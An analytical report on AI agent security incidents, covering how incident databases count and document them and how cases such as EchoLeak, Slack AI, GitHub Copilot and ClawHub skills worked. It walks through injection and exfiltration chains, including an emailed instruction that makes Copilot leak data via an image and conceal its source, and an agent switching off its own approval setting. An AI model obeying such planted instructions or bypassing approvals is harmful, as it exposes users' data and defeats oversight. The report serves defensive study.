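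The AI Incident Database's editors have years of experience with events that are hard to divide into separate incidents. In *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database*, Paeth, Atherton and colleagues reviewed more than 750 incidents to find the ones that were hardest to handle with their methods.

Some incidents have no clear beginning or end. In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, the authorities wrongly accused families of fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm. It is unclear exactly when the algorithm became part of the process, and hard to say when the harm stopped, since many of the children went into foster care. An editor could record the scandal as one incident or as a separate incident for each family. An attack on an agent can also be hard to date if someone plants a false entry in the agent's memory and the agent doesn't act on it until months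 later.

A widely used system may also fail thousands of people in almost the same way, and reports often lack the details needed to tell the cases apart. To handle these cases, the editors created the category of "variant", a separate incident that involves the same system as a known one and has similar causes and harm. Paeth and colleagues expect such groupings to be needed more as companies sell general-purpose systems to more people.

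Uncertainty is the most persistent difficulty. Outsiders can't see a company's logs, and the company itself may not know what happened if the logs were incomplete or destroyed. Saying that an AI system caused a harm means that the harm wouldn't have happened without it, which nobody can observe even with good logs. One classification scheme used in the database deals with this by marking each technical cause as "known" or "potential" and keeping the relevant text and the annotator's reasons. In another scheme, which classifies harms, repeated revisions to the definitions and examples reduced disagreement among annotators but didn't eliminate it.

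Atherton and McGregor's guide turns much of this experience into rules. A campaign normally counts as one incident if the sources describe a single operation with the same actors, tools, targets and aim. An attack on one victim within the campaign can also have its own record if it is independently documented and useful to find separately. The guide excludes proofs of concept unless they lead to harm or nearly do.

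Under the guide, an event normally counts as near harm only if something outside the system prevented the damage, such as a bank employee who stops a fraudulent transfer. It usually doesn't count if a built-in safeguard worked as designed. An attack that an agent's own filter blocked would therefore usually get no incident record in the AI Incident Database, even though it would be a near miss under NIS 2.

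An example shows how much the choice of unit matters. Suppose a researcher finds a flaw in a popular email agent, and the vendor publishes a fix. Two months later, criminals exploit the flaw in a campaign against 40 firms that haven't installed the fix, and 12 news articles cover the campaign.

| What the compiler counts | Records | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws, as in CVE | 1 | The attacks all use the same flaw |
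| Harmful events, as in the AI Incident Database | 1 | The campaign is one incident, with 12 reports attached |
| Disclosures and later exploitation, as in the Agent Incident Registry | 2 | The campaign has its own sources and raises its own question of harm |
| Articles | 12 | Each article is an entry |
| Victims | 40 | Each firm is an entry |

All of these totals are correct, but each depends on something different. If the criminals had attacked 400 firms, only the count of victims would have risen, and more press interest would have raised only the count of articles. If nobody had exploited the flaw, the registry would still have had one record for it, but the AI Incident Database would have had no incident. The database's total could rise to two if one of the 40 firms were, say, a hospital whose case was well documented and worth finding separately.

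An insurer would want to know about all 40 losses, but a team working out how an attacker might get into its own agent has only one route to learn about. Forty records might make that route look more important than it is. The registry's method avoids this, but gives the campaign the same weight as a researcher's test that harmed nobody. Sidhu and colleagues see less of a problem in having several classification schemes, because each suits a different question and one catalogue can use several at once. That only works if editors apply the schemes. The AI Incident Database hosts several, but its editors haven't applied any of them to the whole collection.

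### What the records lack

For 390 of the registry's 487 records, the sources don't show whether a safeguard held or failed. Kumar and colleagues code these cases as "unknown", since a safeguard may have existed even if the article doesn't mention it. The field for what access the agent's tools had is "unknown" in all 487 records. Kumar and colleagues also couldn't analyse the agent's authority, the size of financial losses or whether the damage was reversible, because the sources gave too little detail. Similarly, in 170 of the 289 entries in *AI Hacking Incidents*, nobody has named the model that the attackers used.

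The missing details are the ones a defender needs most. The account of the Claude Code exploit was instructive because it showed which commands required approval and that ping did not. If a record includes only the fact that a coding agent leaked keys, a team can learn that such leaks happen but can't tell whether its own permissions would have prevented this one.

Ezell and colleagues sort the causes of agent incidents into three groups: system factors, contextual factors and cognitive errors. System factors come from how developers trained and built the agent. Contextual factors include the task, the tools and the information the agent encountered. Cognitive errors are visible failures in how the agent took in information, interpreted it, chose a course of action or carried it out. They use the term "cognitive" to sort behaviour and don't assume that agents think as people do.

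When they applied the scheme to EchoLeak, they could say that the software surrounding Copilot had failed to filter the hostile email and block the leak, and that the email had reached a mailbox Copilot could read. They could not say why the model obeyed. It may have failed to distinguish the hidden commands from the user's request, or distinguished them and complied anyway. To find out, an investigator would need the email as Copilot received it, the intermediate prompts and outputs, and the model's reasoning trace (the text it produces while working towards an answer), none of which the public advisories include. The advisories also don't record what Microsoft changed, which an investigator would need to know to judge whether the repair was adequate.

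### What a fuller report would contain

Ezell and colleagues propose that an incident report contain the exact version of the model and system, a description of the tools, and activity logs with the sensitive parts removed. The developer, or the company that deployed the agent, would keep the complete logs and give investigators access on request. For serious cases, they also suggest letting investigators rerun the incident on the same version of the system.

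Their proposal is mainly about safety. Pustozerova and colleagues adapt the idea to attacks and add several fields, including changes to the agent's memory, which could reveal tampering, and the chain of delegation, which could show where a breach began. They would also record messages between agents, since interactions between components can cause a fault even when each component works as intended. The table combines the main elements of both proposals.

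| Information | What investigators would have | What it could help them settle | Main cost or difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Context | Prompts, messages and retrieved content | Which text redirected the agent | Contains personal data and confidential documents |
| Reasoning traces | Text the model produced while working | Whether the model treated a planted instruction as legitimate | May be sensitive, and may not reflect how the model reached its answer |
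| Memory changes | What the agent read and wrote, and where the data came from | When a false entry appeared and what it affected | Requires storing user data for a long time |
| Tool calls | Tools available and tools used, with inputs and responses | Whether a tool was malicious or the agent misused a sound one | Can expose a company's internal systems |
| Delegation | Who started the task, and which identity the agent used at each step | Whose permissions made the action possible | Logged access tokens could be stolen |
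| Autonomy | What the design allowed, and what the agent did without approval | Whether a person had a chance to intervene | No settled way to document it |

The last row involves a distinction that the registry's autonomy field leaves out. Pustozerova and colleagues separate theoretical autonomy, which is what the design permits, from effective autonomy, which is what the agent exercised during the incident. For example, a firm might let its coding agent publish code unattended, even though an employee happened to review and approve the code in the incident. If the record left out the design, readers might conclude that the firm should improve its reviews and miss that the next mistake might get no review at all.

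An agent may borrow the permissions of the person it works for or have its own account. If it opens a file it shouldn't have, knowing which identity it used helps investigators tell whether the firm had granted too much access or somebody had got around the access controls. When one agent delegates work to another, investigators need to trace the request back to whoever made it, because the problem could have started with the original user, either agent or a tool in between.

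Collecting all this seriously intrudes on privacy. An office agent's full context can include colleagues' emails, customers' records and anything else the agent opened. Keeping everything in case of an incident conflicts with the data protection law principle that organisations should collect no more personal data than they need. Ezell and colleagues suggest keeping full logs for a limited period, and longer if an investigation begins or if the agent does risky work such as handling purchases. When they wrote in 2025, Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default and for up to two years after a detected violation of its rules. Anthropic and OpenAI had agreements with some approved customers to store nothing by default, which could make a full investigation impossible.

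Short log retention is a particular problem when an attack develops slowly. The EU's AI Act requires certain logs to be kept for six months, but Pustozerova and colleagues note that a compromise introduced gradually may go unrecognised for longer than that.

Companies also want to protect trade secrets, and detailed reports could give attackers new opportunities. Pustozerova and colleagues describe an attacker who targets a system because its operator must report incidents, hoping the report will reveal confidential information. An attacker who controls an agent might also make it alter the logs. Publishing only totals would not entirely solve the problem, since someone could submit carefully designed reports and use the published figures to work out details of a competitor's incident.

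Pustozerova and colleagues distinguish the evidence a company keeps from the report it discloses, and suggest that the public, investigators and courts could see different amounts of detail. Standard reports would use categories instead of narrative, and each category would be broad enough to contain many incidents, so that nobody could identify a company from an unusual combination of categories.

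Publishing only a broad category for each incident would protect the companies that report, but it would give other defenders less to act on. "Data leak through a permitted command" might be a suitably broad category for the Claude Code exploit, but it omits that the command was ping, a detail another team could act on the same day. Ezell and colleagues point out that if only investigators receive the full details, regulators may lack the technical expertise to analyse them, and outsiders would have little means of checking the conclusions.

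Both proposals would also take a lot of work to carry out. Ezell and colleagues observe that organisations have no secure system for sharing this kind of evidence with each other, and that without regulation their scheme depends on companies volunteering. Pustozerova and colleagues haven't decided which of their fields should be compulsory. They want enough information to reproduce an incident and to judge whether it could happen elsewhere, but they worry that too much paperwork could lead to further failures.

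## Instructions hidden in content that agents read

Many of the vulnerability reports in these catalogues describe indirect prompt injections, like the one in the Claude Code exploit. The agent carries out the planted instruction using access its owner gave it for legitimate work, so the attacker only has to put text where the agent will read it and needs no password or malware.

Simon Willison, one of several people who coined the term "prompt injection" in 2022, collects such findings. *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) lists 17 of them in named products, starting with ChatGPT in April 2023. EchoLeak, the flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, is one of the most thoroughly documented.

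### EchoLeak, stage by stage

Copilot answers employees' questions by searching their organisation's mailboxes, stored files, Teams chats and other data, and passing what it finds to a language model. Only employees can ask it questions, but in January 2025 Aim Labs, Aim Security's research group, found that an outsider could get data out by sending an employee one email. *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* (Ravia, 2025) gives the discoverers' account, and *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) reconstructs the timeline and the safeguards that failed.

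The email first had to reach the model. Copilot retrieves only the items that seem relevant to a question, so the researchers wrote a long email that touched on many common workplace subjects. The employee didn't have to open the email but did have to ask Copilot about something related to one of those subjects. Researchers call the attack "zero-click" because it needs no other action from the victim.

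Microsoft had a classifier meant to catch injected instructions before they reached the model. The email got past the classifier because it was worded as a request to the human recipient and never mentioned AI. Better filtering alone is unlikely to solve this, since ordinary emails often contain instructions too. Ravia adds that developers of such classifiers lack good collections of real injections to train them on.

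Once the email was in the model's context, its instructions were for Copilot to pick out the most sensitive information there, which could include earlier conversation and any file Copilot had fetched. Ravia calls this an "LLM scope violation", in which text from an untrusted source makes the model use data that the source has no right to see. Ordinary access controls didn't prevent this, because Copilot was reading on behalf of an employee who was entitled to the data.

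The researchers still had to get the data out of the company. Copilot could not send email, so they had it put the data into the address of a link in its answer. Microsoft's software removed outside links from answers, but not those written in a less common format. The user would have to click the link, so the researchers then used an image, which the browser tries to load as soon as the answer appears. The browser's security policy blocked images from unknown sites but allowed several Microsoft services. One of these, part of Teams, would fetch an outside address on request, and the researchers used it to send the data to their server.

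The email also contained an instruction never to mention it, so Copilot didn't cite it as a source. According to Reddy and Gujral, the employee would have seen what looked like a broken link or image.

The full attack needed a gap in each of these safeguards. Two of the gaps, in the link filter and the list of approved sites, were fairly ordinary web-security mistakes that Microsoft could fix completely, but it is harder to stop the model from acting on instructions in an email.

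Microsoft deployed a fix on its own servers in May 2025 and disclosed the flaw on 11 June. Reddy and Gujral write that Copilot now strips some kinds of links and images from outside emails. They also mention reports that Microsoft added options to keep outside messages away from Copilot in some situations, though Copilot may then miss an email the employee needs.

Microsoft gave the flaw a severity score of 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026). Both scores estimate how easy and damaging an attack would be, but they don't show whether one took place.

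*Trust No AI* (2024) describes an earlier case of this weakness, a flaw from February 2024 in which an emailed instruction made Copilot search the inbox and hide what it found in a link. The attack worked only if the user clicked the link. Microsoft fixed the flaw that July. Varonis' *SearchLeak*, published in June 2026, describes another way to steal data through Copilot. It starts when the user clicks a crafted link and doesn't depend on Copilot reading an email.

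### The same pattern in other products

Researchers have found similar flaws in Slack AI, which answers questions from a company's Slack messages (PromptArmor, *Data Exfiltration from Slack AI via Indirect Prompt Injection*), in the coding agent GitHub Copilot (Embrace The Red, *GitHub Copilot*), and in Copilot Studio, which companies use to build their own agents (CSO Online, *Copilot and Agentforce fall to form-based prompt injection tricks*, 2026).

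| Case | What the agent read | What it could reach | How data or commands got out | What the vendor changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak, Microsoft 365 Copilot (CVE-2025-32711) | An email from outside the company | The employee's mail, files and chats | An image that the browser loaded automatically | Fixed its servers in May 2025; now strips some links and images from outside emails |
| Slack AI (August 2024) | A message in a public channel the victim had not joined | The victim's private channels | A link the victim had to click | Deployed a patch on 20 August 2024 |
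| GitHub Copilot (CVE-2025-53773) | A code file, web page, GitHub issue or tool response | The project's files, including the agent's own settings | The agent turned off approvals, then ran commands on the developer's machine | Released a fix in August 2025 |
| Copilot Studio (CVE-2026-21520) | A comment field in a form | Customer records in SharePoint lists | An email that the agent sent through Outlook | Patched its own service on 15 January 2026 |

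The Slack attacker needed an account in the victim's workspace, so the attacker had to be an insider or someone who had already taken over an account. Slack AI searched every public channel, even one whose only member was the attacker. When PromptArmor reported the flaw, Slack replied that the evidence was insufficient and that all members were meant to be able to read public channels. That was true, but the flaw let a public message steer an answer drawn from private channels. PromptArmor published its findings on 20 August 2024, and Slack (2024) deployed a patch the same day.

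Exploiting ShareLeak, the Copilot Studio flaw that Capsule Security discovered and named, didn't require a trick with links or images because the agent was allowed to send email. *Microsoft patched a Copilot Studio prompt injection. The data exfiltrated anyway* (2026) reports that the customer's data-loss controls weren't triggered because the email went through an authorised Outlook action. Microsoft's safety mechanisms flagged the request as suspicious but didn't stop it. The leak in the headline happened in Capsule's own tests and doesn't show that the patch failed.

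### The lethal trifecta

Willison uses the term "lethal trifecta" for three conditions that together let an attacker steal data through an agent: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate externally. EchoLeak, Slack AI and Copilot Studio all meet the three conditions, and removing any one would have prevented the theft.

The third condition, a route for data to leave, is easy to underestimate because the route isn't always one of the agent's tools. In Copilot Studio it was a tool, which a list of the agent's permissions would show. In EchoLeak, data left through the browser that displayed Microsoft 365 Copilot's answer, and in Slack AI it left when the user clicked a link. A team that checked only whether its agent could send messages would have approved both Microsoft 365 Copilot and Slack AI.

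The trifecta also describes many agents. An office assistant that can't read private files or incoming mail would be of little use. Blocking the routes by which data could leave usually reduces an agent's usefulness the least, and Willison observes that vendors have mostly fixed these flaws that way. OpenAI's Lockdown Mode, which reached personal ChatGPT accounts in June 2026, takes this approach. It limits the network requests that could carry data to an attacker, but doesn't keep injected instructions out of what ChatGPT reads. In *30 posts tagged "lethal-trifecta"*, Willison welcomes the design because its limits don't depend on an AI system that an attacker could also fool.

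Such limits fail when an approved destination can pass data on. EchoLeak got out through a Microsoft service, and several later demonstrations took similar routes:

- In September 2025 researchers at Noma Security showed that Agentforce, Salesforce's agent product, would load images from an approved domain whose registration had lapsed. They registered it themselves and received customer data there.
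- In January 2026 PromptArmor got files out of Claude Cowork, Anthropic's general office agent, by having it upload them to an attacker's account with Anthropic, whose own domain was on the approved list.
- In July 2026 Willison described how Ayush Paul got Claude to reveal a user's name, home city and employer. Claude could not visit an address that an attacker had asked it to compose, but it could follow links on a page it had already opened, so Paul had it spell out the answers by choosing links letter by letter.

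Blocking one way of sending data out may leave others open. Salesforce responded to Noma's finding by restricting the addresses Agentforce could link to. Capsule then planted an instruction in a public sales form that made the agent email out customer records, and named the flaw PipeLeak. CSO Online reports that Salesforce called this route "configuration-specific" and pointed to an optional setting that has a person approve the agent's actions.

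Capsule's chief executive, Naor Paz, objected that an agent whose every operation needs approval isn't really an agent. Paz sells an automated alternative, but an experiment Anthropic published in August 2026 gives another reason to doubt that requiring human approval is a good remedy. During a session with a coding agent, 1,053 paid testers each received one request to approve a clearly dangerous command, and only 13.6% refused. Anthropic reports that auto mode, in which software makes these decisions instead, would have blocked 89% of the commands. Anthropic was making auto mode the default for most of its plans at the time, so it had an interest in the comparison. Even so, the low refusal rate suggests that a record marked "human approval required" is weak evidence that anybody would have stopped an attack.

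### Injections that don't steal data

The GitHub Copilot flaw doesn't fit the trifecta well. The agent could write to files in the developer's project without asking for approval, and one of those files contained the setting that controlled whether it needed approval. An injected instruction could therefore make the agent change the setting and then run whatever commands the attacker wanted. Embrace The Red, a security research blog, demonstrated this by opening the calculator on the developer's machine, then downloading malware and connecting the machine to a remote control server.

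None of this requires private data. An attacker might want to destroy files, add the machine to a network of hijacked computers or slip malicious code into the project. A team applying the trifecta might still have noticed a danger, because Copilot needed to be able to run commands, and commands can usually send data out too. But the team could also have wrongly concluded that an agent with no secrets within reach was safe.

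Embrace The Red found other files with the same problem, including one that defines tasks for the editor to run. Developers often use several agents on one project and keep all the configuration files in the same folder, so an injected instruction could make one agent loosen the restrictions on another. The blog recommends that a person approve file changes before they take effect. Experience with approvals elsewhere suggests that keeping the settings where the agent can't change them would be more dependable.

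Slack AI could also do harm without leaking data. In a second demonstration, PromptArmor planted a message that made it answer a question about a colleague's posts with a link to a phishing page. An employee may trust a link from the company's own software more than one from a stranger. OpenAI warns that an injection can make ChatGPT's answers less accurate even in Lockdown Mode. Someone who makes a purchase or a medical decision based on such an answer could be harmed even though no data left the system.

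A broader test would keep untrusted content as the first condition, and its second would cover anything the agent can do that an attacker would want, such as sending out private data, changing a file, running a command, making a payment or misleading the user. The trifecta is still the quicker check for data theft.

### Whether newer agents still obey

All of these conditions concern what happens if the model follows the planted instruction. Models vary in whether they follow it, and the same model may behave differently from one attempt to the next. Embrace The Red found that hiding the instruction in invisible characters made its attack on GitHub Copilot much less reliable, and that models commonly refused.

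Newer agents resist these attacks far better. Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to test coding agents in July 2026 on 72 injection scenarios that Anthropic had not seen. None of 720 attempts succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 in auto mode. However, if repeated attempts at the same scenario tend to have the same result, the test is closer to 72 independent trials than to 720, and zero successes in 72 trials is consistent with a true success rate of up to about 4%. Real attackers can also keep revising an attack until it works.

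Willison would like more independent confirmation, and suggests a case that auto mode might not catch. A software package's instructions could include a step that uses a second, malicious package to fetch some files before running the tests. This is a normal request, and a careful developer might also follow it. Evidence about coding agents in auto mode also may not apply to office assistants or customer-service agents, which run on different software and often on cheaper models.

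### Attacks outside research

Nobody has documented a victim of any of the four flaws in the table. Microsoft reported no known exploitation of EchoLeak, and Slack reported "no evidence at this time of unauthorized access to customer data". STAR Labs' *GitHub Copilot and Visual Studio* (2025) gives Microsoft's status for the GitHub Copilot flaw as "Not Exploited". In MITRE's official record for the Copilot Studio flaw, *Copilot Studio Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026), the US cybersecurity agency CISA lists exploitation as "none". *Compositional Threat Analysis* adds a fifth case without known victims, ShadowLeak, in which hidden text in an email could make ChatGPT's Deep Research agent send inbox data to an attacker.

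These statements are weaker than they may sound. Slack made its statement the day after the patch, and CISA's assessment was dated 24 January 2026, nine days after Microsoft's. On EchoLeak, Ravia goes further than most and writes that Microsoft "confirmed that no customers were affected", but a company can miss an attack. In ShadowLeak the data would have left from the AI provider's servers, so the victim's browser and the employer's monitoring software might have recorded nothing.

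Attackers also had time to exploit these flaws. Microsoft took about four months to fix EchoLeak after Aim Labs reported it, and the Copilot Studio flaw stayed open for 52 days after Capsule found it. Reddy and Gujral say that coordinated disclosure prevented harm from EchoLeak. It did remove the opportunity for an attack, but nobody knows whether an attacker would have found the flaw.

Titles can make these demonstrations look like thefts. The title of the OECD monitor's entry on Capsule's findings, *Prompt Injection Attacks Lead to Data Leaks* (2026), suggests that companies lost data, but the summary describes vulnerabilities that a security firm discovered. Reddy and Gujral's subtitle calls EchoLeak a "real-world" exploit, which is accurate only in that the product was real.

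In the Agent Incident Registry, Kumar and colleagues recorded 285 vulnerability reports and research demonstrations, five of which had real consequences. A successful injection by criminals would instead be among the 110 attacks seen in the wild, 92 of which harmed somebody. Both groups include attacks other than injection, so neither five nor 92 is a count of injection victims. Embrace The Red's site is the first source for 75 of the 336 records in which a generative agent acted, and none of those 75 involved realised harm. The five flaws named in this part of the record have no documented victims, but that doesn't establish that injection has never harmed anyone.

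People have certainly manipulated some deployed systems. In January 2024 the delivery company DPD switched off its customer-service bot after customers found that it would swear on command. The customers typed the commands themselves, and the result was embarrassing rather than costly. In September 2025 Willison told *The Economist* that nobody had yet lost millions of dollars to prompt injection. He still predicted a disaster involving coding agents in 2026, and wrote that August that he would "dearly like to be proved wrong".

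Pustozerova and colleagues also find few documented attacks on AI systems in operation, and suggest that criminals prefer cheaper and more reliable methods such as phishing and stolen passwords. The studies they cite date from 2023 and 2024, before most companies had agents worth attacking. Their explanation is also more convincing for attacks that must be optimised against a particular model than for planted instructions. Finding EchoLeak took expert work, but anyone who knew the method before May 2025 could have used it just by sending an email.

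## Stolen credentials, hostile components and ordinary software flaws

In many recorded breaches of agent products, attackers tampered with a component that the agent loads, stole a credential that it holds, or exploited a common flaw in the software around it, without needing to trick the model. These methods are older than language models, and what the agent added differs from case to case.

### Components that agents load

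In September 2025 the security company Koi reported what it called the first malicious MCP server in real use. Postmark, a service for sending email, publishes an MCP server on GitHub so that agents can send messages through it. A developer copied the code and uploaded it as "postmark-mcp" to npm, a public registry of JavaScript packages. Version 1.0.16 added one line of code that sent a blind copy of every outgoing email to an outside address. Postmark says it had no involvement and had never published its server on npm.

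The model worked as intended. When a user asked for an email, the agent called the right tool, but the tool sent both the email and a copy that the agent couldn't see.

Koi admits that its estimate of the damage is a guess. It started from 1,500 downloads a week and assumed that 20% were in active use, that each of those was a separate organisation, and that each organisation sent 10 to 50 emails a day. That gives 300 organisations and 3,000 to 15,000 stolen emails a day. According to The Hacker News (2025), a security news site, the package had 1,643 downloads in total. Neither Koi nor Postmark names any victims, and the number could be far lower than 300, because one organisation may download a package many times and automated systems download packages too.

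Koi also describes the case as a betrayal of trust that the developer had built over 15 working versions, and warns that a tool can be legitimate for months before it turns malicious. The Hacker News reports, however, that the developer uploaded the package on 15 September and added the backdoor two days later. A company that waited a few weeks before installing any new package would have avoided this one.

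An ordinary mail program that loaded the package would have leaked its messages in the same way, but an agent may run the tool hundreds of times without anyone checking what it sends. Koi adds that developers often install MCP servers themselves, so the servers never appear in the company's software inventory or go through its supplier checks. The point is plausible, though Koi sells a product that checks such components.

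OSV's *MAL-2026-5481* (2026), an entry in a public database of problems in open-source software, describes another fake server, an npm package that impersonated the official MCP server for the Postgres database. Its code ran as soon as somebody installed the package, without an agent having to call it, and sent out the name of the machine.

The tampered extension for Amazon Q Developer, a coding assistant, reached users through the vendor's own release process. AWS's *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025) traces the problem to a GitHub token with more access than it should have had. An attacker used the token to add malicious code to the extension's public repository, and the build system automatically included that code in version 1.84.0.

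AWS found that users had received the code but that a syntax error stopped it from running, so it changed nothing in any customer's environment. According to the CVE description in Tenable's *CVE-2025-8217*, the code does start when the editor launches, but the error prevents it from calling Amazon Q's command-line tool. On either account, everyone who installed version 1.84.0 was exposed, but the attack failed. The case still has a CVE number, and under Kumar and colleagues' definitions it would be an attack in the wild without realised harm.

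The agent mattered more to this attacker's plan than in the Postmark case. The code was meant to call Amazon Q, which was already installed and trusted on the developer's machine, so the attacker could have used the agent's abilities instead of supplying separate malware. The method of entry was conventional and could have worked against any software with an overly privileged token and an automatic release process.

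### Poisoned skills

Users of OpenClaw, the open-source agent, can extend it with "skills", packages made up largely of written instructions, which they download from a marketplace called ClawHub. The Hacker News (2026) reported in February that Koi had audited 2,857 skills and found 341 (12%) to be malicious. Of these, 335 belonged to one campaign, ClawHavoc, which used fake prerequisites to install known malware that steals data from Macs. Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, cites a higher figure from Bitdefender, which found malicious code in about 17% of the skills it analysed. Both percentages describe the skills on offer, not the skills people installed. The registry counts each campaign once, so the 335 ClawHavoc skills would make a single record.

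It is unclear how far these skills relied on tricking users and how far on agents following their instructions. Unit 42 describes two skills from May 2026 that copied ClawHavoc's method. According to their instructions, neither would work until somebody had visited a web page and pasted a command from it into a terminal. Unit 42 writes in one place that the user had to do this and in another that the agent did it. Tricking a user into pasting a command is an old technique, but an agent that runs the command is obeying hostile text, much as in a prompt injection.

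After the first campaigns, ClawHub began scanning skills for malware, but between February and May Unit 42 still found five malicious skills that the scanners had not blocked. One skill's creator had added 22 megabytes of padding to a file, because many scanners skip very large files.

Two of the five depended on the model following instructions. One, money-radar, presented itself as a financial adviser. It told the agent to fetch a product list from the publisher's server before answering any question and to always use its referral links, which earned the publisher commission. The other, letssendit, had agents pool cryptocurrency in its operator's wallet before the launch of a new token, which the operator could buy first at the lowest price. Unit 42 gives no figure for losses from either skill.

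According to Unit 42, a skill's instructions carry the agent's full authority, so a malicious skill can use the agent's files, command line and logged-in accounts without exploiting any flaw. Unit 42's parent company, Palo Alto Networks, sells protection against this, and its products now include Koi's, so Unit 42 and Koi, the two main sources on ClawHub, share a commercial interest.

### Credentials that agents hold

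Drift is an AI chat agent that companies put on their websites to talk to visitors. To be useful, it needs access to their other systems, such as Salesforce, where many companies keep customer records. Companies grant this access with OAuth tokens, digital keys that let one program act inside another without a password. In August 2025, an attacker used tokens stolen from Drift to take data from many of the companies that used it.

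The *Trust Center* page of Clari/Salesloft, which owns Drift, summarises an investigation by Mandiant, a Google-owned security company. Between March and June 2025 the attacker had access to Salesloft's GitHub account, where they downloaded code and added a guest user. They then got into Drift's cloud environment and obtained customers' tokens. Early in September CyberScoop pointed out that Salesloft had not explained how the attacker entered the GitHub account or reached the cloud environment. Mandiant's later summary adds that the attacker used GitHub access tokens to search for secrets and took other secrets from stored settings, but it doesn't explain the original break-in.

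One of the victims, the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare (2025), published a timeline of what the attacker did next. On 12 August the attacker logged in to Cloudflare's Salesforce account with a stolen credential. Over the following days they listed what the account held, counted the records and looked up how many requests Salesforce would allow. On 17 August they copied the text of Cloudflare's support cases in just over three minutes, then deleted the export job to hide the theft. Cloudflare reconstructed what had happened from the remaining logs. Salesloft cut Drift's connections to Salesforce on 20 August, but Cloudflare did not learn that it was affected until 23 August.

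Customers sometimes paste passwords or keys into support requests. Cloudflare searched the stolen text, found 104 of its own API tokens and replaced them all. It saw no suspicious activity involving any of them. Larsen, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift*, conclude that the attacker's main aim was to harvest credentials, since the attacker searched the stolen data for passwords and cloud access keys that might give access to other systems.

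Estimates of the number of victims differ by a factor of more than 30. Google told The Hacker News (2025) that it knew of over 700 "potentially impacted" organisations, while 22 companies had confirmed by early September that the breach affected them (The Hacker News, 2025). The figure of 700 may include customers whose tokens the attacker never used, and the 22 exclude victims that had not yet come forward. Cloudflare writes of "hundreds" of affected organisations, which suggests that 22 was much too low. The theft also extended beyond Salesforce, though Larsen and colleagues report that the attacker read email from only a very small number of Google Workspace accounts.

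CyberScoop's *Hundreds of Salesforce customers impacted by attack spree* linked the thefts in its headline to a "third-party AI agent". The description is accurate, but the AI's behaviour played no part in the thefts. Nobody manipulated the chatbot, and it made no decision that helped the attacker. Every step in Cloudflare's timeline could have happened if Drift had been a simple contact form with the same tokens.

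Drift contributed to the breach by storing access tokens for many companies' systems in one place. Other software that connects business systems creates the same danger, but agents may well make it worse, because an agent becomes more useful with each system it can reach. A company that carefully limits its agent's permissions can still lose data if the vendor stores the tokens badly. Salesloft told its partners that genuine Drift traffic came only from a known set of internet addresses. Customers who had restricted the tokens to those addresses would probably have blocked the attacker's logins.

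### Common flaws in agent platforms

In March 2026 CodeWall, a start-up that sells automated security testing, announced that its AI agent had broken into Lilli, the internal AI platform of the consulting firm McKinsey. Consultants use Lilli to search the firm's research, analyse documents and discuss client work. According to CodeWall's *How We Hacked McKinsey's AI Platform*, the agent found public documentation for more than 200 endpoints (the addresses at which Lilli's software accepts requests), 22 of which didn't require a login.

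One of these open endpoints saved users' searches to a database. The software handled the search text safely but copied the field names in each request straight into a database command, so an attacker could put their own commands in a field name. This is SQL injection, one of the oldest kinds of software flaw. Over 15 attempts, the agent worked out the command's structure from error messages and began to receive real data.

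CodeWall says that within two hours the agent could read and change the whole database, which held 46.5 million chat messages and 57,000 user accounts, and that 728,000 files were also exposed. These figures count what somebody could have taken. CodeWall says it accessed only what it needed to confirm the flaws and their extent. McKinsey's *Statement on strengthening safeguards within the Lilli tool* (2026) confirms the vulnerability but reports that the firm's investigation found no evidence that the researcher or any other outsider had accessed client data.

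Both accounts can be true. CodeWall mentions retrieving an employee's identifier, which is not client data. But as D'Angelo points out in *McKinsey's Lilli Looks More Like an API Security Failure*, CodeWall didn't publish the exact requests it sent, so outsiders can't check the full claim. The AI Incident Database's *McKinsey & Company* page, which lists the case as Incident 1412, accordingly says that the agent "reportedly" obtained access and "allegedly" exposed the data.

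D'Angelo considers the Lilli incident a failure of application security that happened to reach an AI system. Rajat Rai, a security director quoted in The Stack, agrees that it "wasn't an AI vulnerability at its core", but sees a new danger in what the flaw exposed. The database also held Lilli's system prompts, and an attacker who could rewrite them could have made Lilli give consultants subtly wrong advice or drop its safeguards, without changing any code. Nobody has reported that this happened. CodeWall says such a change would leave no trace in the logs, though that depends on whether the company records changes to its database.

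Lilli also gathered a lot of sensitive material behind one interface. Besides the conversations, CodeWall found 3.68 million document fragments that the AI used to answer questions. A conventional document archive can be as large, but it doesn't usually hold a transcript of what each employee asked about it.

### Whether attackers prefer the conventional route

Pustozerova and colleagues also count supply-chain compromise among the cheap, reliable methods they think attackers prefer, and much of the evidence from 2025 and 2026 fits their claim. ClawHavoc is especially relevant because the attackers used 335 skills to deliver existing malware, even though a skill's text goes straight to the model and they could have written instructions for stealing whatever the agent could reach.

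Other attackers exploited a flaw in LMDeploy, software for running language models, within hours of its disclosure. AI intruders also use simple methods. PointGuard AI's *AI Security Incident Tracker* describes a security exercise in which Google's Gemini guessed passwords, reused credentials from public code repositories and accessed three real companies' systems.

Kumar and colleagues sort the ways incidents began into eight families, including malicious components, conventional vulnerabilities and indirect prompt injection. Totals for these three would be better evidence than a handful of cases, but the paper doesn't give them, and it puts 113 records in a residual "other" family. Of the 69 records in which the AI was a target, 29 (42%) involved realised harm, compared with 33% of the 380 in which an agent acted. The difference could easily reflect which events people publish.

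At least one catalogue seems to contradict the claim. The most common security category in the catalogue by AIMultiple, a technology research firm, is the hijacking of an agent's goal, usually through prompt injection. The firm attributes 15 incidents to exposed data and poor access control, with causes such as open share links and weak passwords. But researchers publish many injections, often without any victim, so a count of published cases is weak evidence of which methods criminals choose.

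Conventional thefts may also be easier to detect. Cloudflare could reconstruct the Drift theft even after the attacker had deleted the job, whereas an injection such as ShadowLeak might have left nothing in the victim's own logs. Whoever wrote money-radar and letssendit evidently thought that instructing an agent was an easy way to make money. The claim therefore describes the known attacks reasonably well, but a team would be unwise to neglect injection because of it, since an injection may take no more than an email.

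### Which of these breaches are agent incidents

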